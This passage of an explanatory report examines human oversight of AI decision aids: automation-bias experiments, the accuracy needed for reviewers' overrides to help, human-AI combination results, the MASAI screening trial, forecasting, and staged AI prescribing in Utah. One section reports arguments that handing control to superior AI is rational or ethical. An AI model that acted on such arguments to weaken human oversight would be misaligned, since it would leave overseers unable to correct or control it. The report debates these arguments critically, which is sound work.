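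An explanation can also describe the system's general faults. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 American laypeople to make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of how biased the AI was and against which group. The recommendations were right half the time, and the researchers generated the bias figures at random.

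Daish and colleagues report that decisions with the chart were fairer than decisions people made alone. Their measure of fairness was the average gap between each person's accuracy on Black and White candidates, regardless of direction. But participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the AI and the chart. The eight decisions made alone included only four candidates from each group, so one extra mistake creates a gap of 25 percentage points. The second row of the table gives the average gap to expect from people who have no racial bias and are right 60 per cent of the time.

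| | Alone (8 decisions) | With AI (16) | With AI and bias chart (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy gap between Black and White candidates | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap expected from unbiased people by chance | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 76 | 73 | 65 |

The unequal numbers of decisions could therefore account for the whole improvement in fairness. Daish and colleagues simulated their design beforehand and judged that the difference did not matter, but the calculation in the table suggests that it did, so the evidence that the chart improved fairness is weaker than the evidence that it reduced usability. People agreed with the AI 57 per cent of the time with the chart and 59 per cent without it, which was not a significant difference.

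### Professionals who knew the AI discriminated

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct a discriminatory AI when they could see what it was doing (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well at the addition task or repaid more of the loan.

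About a third of the professionals decided without AI advice. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how many plus or minus marks each applicant received for gender and nationality.

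The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to prefer women to men with similar qualifications. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair AI and became a preference for men among those who used the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. Its bias affected the professionals' choices despite the warning and the explanation. Everyone who used the generic AI received both, so the experiment cannot show what they would have chosen without them.

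Participants did not follow either AI very closely. Even when one applicant had a much higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, because following either AI fully would have earned most participants significantly more. Advice can therefore bias decisions even when people reject much of it, if it consistently pushes their choices one way.

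The payments rewarded picking good performers but not treating applicants fairly. The generic AI was also somewhat more accurate than the fair one on the data used to build them, so a professional who noticed the discrimination still had a financial reason to follow the generic AI's advice. This setup is somewhat realistic, since participants said in later interviews that they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

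The Commission's summary of the research (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. An employer would probably achieve more by removing the bias from the system, since the fair AI eliminated the preference for women. But it left the professionals' preference for Germans in place, so the employer would still have to check the final decisions.

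### Holding people accountable for accuracy

Accountability has worked better on students than on professionals. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified friendly and enemy forces with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. They made more mistakes with the less reliable aid, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers had made accountable.

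Mosier and colleagues made professional pilots accountable, but the pilots did not improve significantly, perhaps because a formal demand from researchers adds little when their job already makes them responsible for passengers' lives. Reminders alone also seem weak. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which telling people that they were responsible for the final choice did not help, but showing them separate ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score did.

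What people are held accountable for also affects whether they check advice. The students were accountable for accuracy, so they had a reason to check the aid, while judges facing elections had a reason to follow the official tool. To reward checking, a manager could review a random sample of decisions, including some in which staff agreed with the system, and ask what evidence supported each one. This takes time from experienced staff and works only if they can establish the right answer afterwards.

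### Planted errors and feedback

People who rarely find errors in advice have little reason to keep checking it. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though the training did not completely eliminate insufficient checking.

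Airport security uses a similar method during live screening. Software inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that the weapon was not real. An organisation that plants wrong recommendations to measure deference could likewise tell its reviewers afterwards which ones were planted.

Feedback matters because experience alone may not teach people when to distrust a system. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, participants copied more of the AI's mistakes in the second half of the assisted task than in the first. The professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues complained that nobody told them whether their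 decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well.

Planting too many errors can make reviewers reject good advice. If a tool is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and the organisation plants errors in another 9 per cent, reviewers will see ten times as many errors as the tool makes. Planting fewer errors would distort their expectations less but give them less practice. Reviewers may also learn to find only the kinds of error that the organisation plants.

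### Withholding unreliable advice

A system can also be designed to give advice only where it is reliable. Suppose a tool makes recommendations on 1,000 files. It rates 850 of them as high-confidence, of which 17 are wrong. The other 150 are low-confidence, and 60 of those are wrong. Hiding the low-confidence recommendations removes 60 of the 77 wrong ones, along with 90 correct ones. This improves decisions if reviewers get more of those 150 files right without the advice than with it.

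Withholding advice that is unlikely to help targets mistaken reliance, unlike a general warning. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2023) tested an algorithm that gave advice only when it was likely to improve the person's decision. In a large online experiment, people decided better with this algorithm than when they received advice every time.

Developers can also change the advice itself, which does not depend on busy clinicians becoming more vigilant. BrainFacts describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. An AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, and automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes, or less than 2 per cent of diagnoses. The researchers then used what they had learned about the AI's errors to adjust the model and make it less likely to mislead clinicians.

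The drawback is that people may check the remaining advice less because it is more reliable. In the example, the tool is right about 98 per cent of the files it advises on, and the 17 remaining errors could be very hard to catch. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* describes research in which people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made people worse at detecting even obvious errors. Reviewers may also take a lack of advice to mean that a file has no problems, so the screen should state clearly when the tool has no reliable answer.

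All of this depends on how accurately the tool estimates when its advice is likely to be wrong. If it assigns high confidence to its worst mistakes, people will still see them even when uncertain advice is withheld.

### Testing people and the system together

Most of the evidence on these measures comes from students and online volunteers. Pilots, radiologists, clinicians, recruiters and bankers took part in some of the experiments, but only in simulations or research tasks. An organisation therefore cannot assume that a measure will work for its own staff.

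Walter (2023) proposes using human monitors for AI only in applications where they have been proven to prevent harm. An article in The Parliament Magazine called for the EU's AI Act to require tests of whether monitors do so. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires effective oversight but does not specify a test of whether overseers catch a system's errors.

A lender could test measures like these by giving its loan officers past applications for which it knows whether the borrower repaid. Some officers would decide alone, some with the AI's recommendation, and some with the recommendation and a safeguard, such as making an initial decision before they see it. The lender would then measure how often each group rejected wrong advice and accepted good advice. Comparing the officers' decisions with the AI's own would show whether the officers improved on them.

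The test needs many more AI errors than an ordinary set of files contains. If the AI is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, 200 files will include about ten errors. If officers catch seven of the ten, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. If they catch 70 out of 100, the range narrows to about 60 to 79 per cent. The lender could add files that the AI got wrong, but officers who keep finding errors may become more alert than they would be at work.

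Without a test of whether human reviewers catch errors, adding a reviewer may make people trust a system more without making it safer. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* points to a growing number of studies in which people felt more comfortable with AI when a person was involved, but the evidence that this person reduces errors remains limited. The article recommends that organisations first decide what the person is for. If a loan officer's role is to explain refusals and handle objections, a test of error detection would not show how well they do it.

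By testing before deployment, the lender can still change the screen, the workload or the AI itself, instead of expecting each officer to resist bad advice. But officers may work more carefully during a test than they do a year later, so the lender would need to repeat the test with a small sample of everyday files. It would also need to test again after each major update, because officers who have learned where the old version failed may look for errors in the wrong places.

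## What does limiting AI influence cost when the system judges better?

When an AI system judges better than the people who check it, letting them overrule it usually adds errors. People and AI can still do better together than either does alone (researchers call this complementarity), but only if people can tell when to trust their own judgement over the system's.

### How accurate overrides have to be

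Suppose a system is right in 90 per cent of yes-or-no cases and its reviewer, working alone, is right in 80 per cent. In 1,000 cases, the system makes 100 errors and the reviewer makes 200. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 260 cases. The system is right in 180 of these and the reviewer in 80.

A reviewer who always defers to the system gets 900 decisions right, compared with 800 for one who never defers. A reviewer who always knew when to insist on their own answer would get 980 right. Each override either removes an error or adds one, so review improves on the system alone only if more than half of the overrides are correct.

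This is difficult because the reviewer is wrong in 180 of the disagreements and right in only 80. Insisting improves the results only if they insist on more right answers than wrong ones, so they must be more than 2.25 times as likely to insist when they are right (180 divided by 80). For example, if they insist on 60 of their 80 right answers, they must insist on fewer than 60 of their 180 wrong ones.

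The doctors in Campagner and colleagues' studies fell far short of this. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept 83 per cent of their right answers and 67 per cent of their wrong ones, a ratio of only about 1.25. A reviewer who did the same would get about 847 of the 1,000 cases right, more than when working alone but fewer than the system.

The required ratio rises quickly as the system improves. In the table, the reviewer is always right 80 per cent of the time.

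| System's accuracy | Disagreements per 1,000 cases | Reviewer is right in | Ratio needed to improve on the system | Best possible accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 320 | 160 | More than 1 | 96% |
| 90% | 260 | 80 | More than 2.25 | 98% |
| 95% | 230 | 40 | More than 4.75 | 99% |
| 99% | 206 | 8 | More than 24.75 | 99.8% |

Real cases are often less favourable because some are hard for both the reviewer and the system. If the reviewer shares 50 of the 100 errors made by the system that is 90 per cent accurate, the required ratio rises from 2.25 to 3.

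### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly before the spread of current language models. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

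Whether combining people with AI improved results depended on which performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. The person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems studied.

One experiment used the same design for different tasks. People were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and when they worked with it they were still less accurate than the AI alone. In identifying birds, where people were better than the AI, the two together were much more accurate than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

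Comparing the combination of people and AI with whichever does better alone is a strict test. In a small experiment, either may come out ahead partly by luck, which makes the combination look worse than it is. An organisation also has to choose between people and AI before it knows which will do better.

Studies of generative AI show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35), though the second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. A plausible reason is that people with a separate job do not have to decide when to overrule the system, but studies that divided the work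 may also have differed in other ways.

According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and overlooked how much its prediction depended on the same information as their own. A misleading X-ray can mislead both, so the AI's agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

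Results with language models are more encouraging, but the doctors still fall short of the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Access to GPT-4 hardly changed their scores, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered exam questions before and after seeing answers from CORA, a language model that cites medical sources. Their accuracy rose by 12 percentage points.

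| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Diagnosing written cases, GPT-4 (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Dermatology questions, CORA | 71% | 83% | 87% (implied by the published counts) |

The dermatology counts also show how often the doctors were right to override CORA. In 219 of the 736 decisions, either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. The doctors rejected CORA's answer in 92 of these cases and were right to do so in 31, about a third.

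The doctors relied heavily on the citations. When CORA was wrong and a doctor had started with the right answer, the doctor abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases if a citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 2 of 25 if none did. Apparent support also made doctors more willing to accept CORA's correct answers, so hiding the citations would probably have done more harm than good.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *First, do NOHARM*, a study closer to clinical work. They asked 101 American physicians to write treatment plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' plans, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone, partly because the physicians often left out GPT-5.4's good suggestions. Plans that included those suggestions would have scored higher than both the physicians and the AI. Even the best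 system made potentially severe errors in 2.9 per cent of cases, so none was safe enough to follow blindly.

Some kinds of override are more reliable than others. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined radiologists' everyday use of an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Follow-up scans supported the radiologists more often when they diagnosed a clot the AI had missed than when they dismissed one it had flagged. The comparison is imperfect because treatment can dissolve a clot before the next scan. Still, a hospital could reasonably let radiologists add findings freely but ask for a second opinion before they dismiss one of the AI's.

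### Testing a larger role in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a larger role for AI before screening programmes adopted it. Two radiologists normally read every breast scan. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes how an AI system in the trial rated each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists made the final decision.

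*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 randomly assigned women. The figures for workload and cancers found come from Sánchez.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
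| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

In this trial, screening in which two people read every scan found 14 fewer cancers per 10,000 women than AI-supported screening and took about 80 per cent more reading work.

The trial's main test was whether AI-supported reading led to more cancers between screenings. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 per cent higher. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, and the data ruled out an increase of more than about 18 per cent. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers found with AI would never have caused harm. It also tested the AI's rating and its marks together, so it cannot show which helped.

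### Forecasting, where the gap has nearly closed

AI systems have quickly caught up with professional forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI bots on questions about future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The latest lead is far too small to distinguish from chance.

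Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The choice of AI also mattered, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are close. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion about "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that language models have not matched them in its work for clients, although it admits the sample is small. It also cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, which had disappeared by 2026.

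Good Judgment makes a better argument in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, which recommends using superforecasters and AI together. Combining their forecasts can improve accuracy most when the two are equally accurate, as the first row of the override table shows. A cap that keeps people involved in forecasting may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly at present, but it could reduce accuracy substantially if AI systems become much more accurate than people.

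### The argument over avoidable errors

In the example with 1,000 cases, the system alone makes 100 errors, and a reviewer with the doctors' habits raises that to about 153. Supporters of a larger role for AI hold that whoever insists on the review is responsible for the extra 53. These errors are easy to overlook because each one looks like an ordinary human mistake. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) describes the strongest form of this view, that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Its supporters draw a comparison with driving, which they think people should do less once autonomous cars are demonstrably safer.

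Opponents reply that a system can be accurate at the wrong task. Sánchez gives the example of an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, predicting illness instead of cost raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Someone had to choose what the algorithm would predict, and its accuracy at predicting costs could not show whether that choice was right.

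A widely used system can also repeat the same error everywhere. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers who checked 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors had kept the final say, but each saw only a few patients and could not tell how badly the model was doing overall. The case therefore supports independent testing more than sign-off by individual doctors.

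People may lose the skill they need to take over when an AI system fails. In the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI, their doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Other changes over those months could explain the drop, and no other study in Sánchez's review measured the effect directly. If doctors did lose skill, keeping them in charge did not prevent it, and they would also need regular practice without AI.

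Responsibility is also unsettled. A doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following wrong advice, or for ignoring advice that was correct. Leaving the doctor in charge can also shield the company that supplied the advice from liability.

Testing, unassisted practice and clearer liability rules could reduce these last three problems without leaving every decision to a worse judge. Questions of value and legitimacy are different. A town council may choose a worse bus route than a planning system would, but it still has the right to choose because residents elected it and can remove it.

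### The dispute among AI companies

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much authority to give AI. Mills, citing unnamed sources, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will, and often should, give authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic.

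Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his reply that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" to gain efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that he opposed handing government to AI but thought more independence for AI was clearly desirable in many cases of "AI driving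 a car, designing a cancer drug, or writing software end-to-end". *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that the reply did not address his earlier remarks.

Wang, Altman and Amodei disagree less in their public statements than the headlines suggest. Wang and Altman objected to giving up control of society or the future, which does not settle whether a doctor should be able to overrule a more accurate diagnostic system. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is useful, but some decisions involve both, as when a court detains a defendant based on a prediction that the person will miss a court date. The three men also lead competing businesses, and Anthropic had gone public the week before, so each had a commercial reason to reassure the public.

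### Fixed caps and roles that widen

A fixed cap is easy to understand and hard for a supplier to weaken, but new evidence can quickly make it outdated. Someone who set a limit on AI forecasting in mid-2025, when the professionals led by 20 points, would have had to reconsider it within a year. The alternative is to expand the system's role in stages as evidence shows that it performs well.

Utah is trying this with an AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. It serves adults with mild or moderate acne and can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

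1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily.
3. After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample.

The state's agreement with the company, Utah Department of Commerce's *AGREEMENT BETWEEN THE OFFICE OF ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE POLICY* (2026), runs for 12 months, during which the AI moves from advising to deciding. The agreement forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's output, which partly answers the objection about responsibility. The company also cannot change the safety protocol without the state's written approval.

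The first stage can detect only fairly common errors. If physicians find no harmful prescription among 100 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. Both figures assume that physicians notice every error, but they may miss some because they see the AI's choice before making their own. For the same reason, Nolla's statement that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations is weak evidence of accuracy. A better test would have physicians prescribe for some patients without seeing the AI's choice.

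Reaching a set number of patients is also a poor reason to widen the system's role unless the results are good. The state could set a maximum error rate for each stage. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the system needs approval as a medical device.

Widening an AI system's influence in stages suits decisions about acne, because most mistakes are mild and show up within weeks. It does not suit bail decisions, because a court never learns how the people it detained would have behaved if released. It also cannot settle who has the right to decide, since a long record of good advice would not give an AI system a claim to vote in a cabinet.

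It should be possible to narrow an AI system's role after widening it, especially when the system is updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a breast-screening model on past scans. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1 per cent for the older one. Under a rule like MASAI's, such a change would alter which scans get a second reader. This update looks like an improvement, but a clinic would not know whether the next one was until somebody had tested it.
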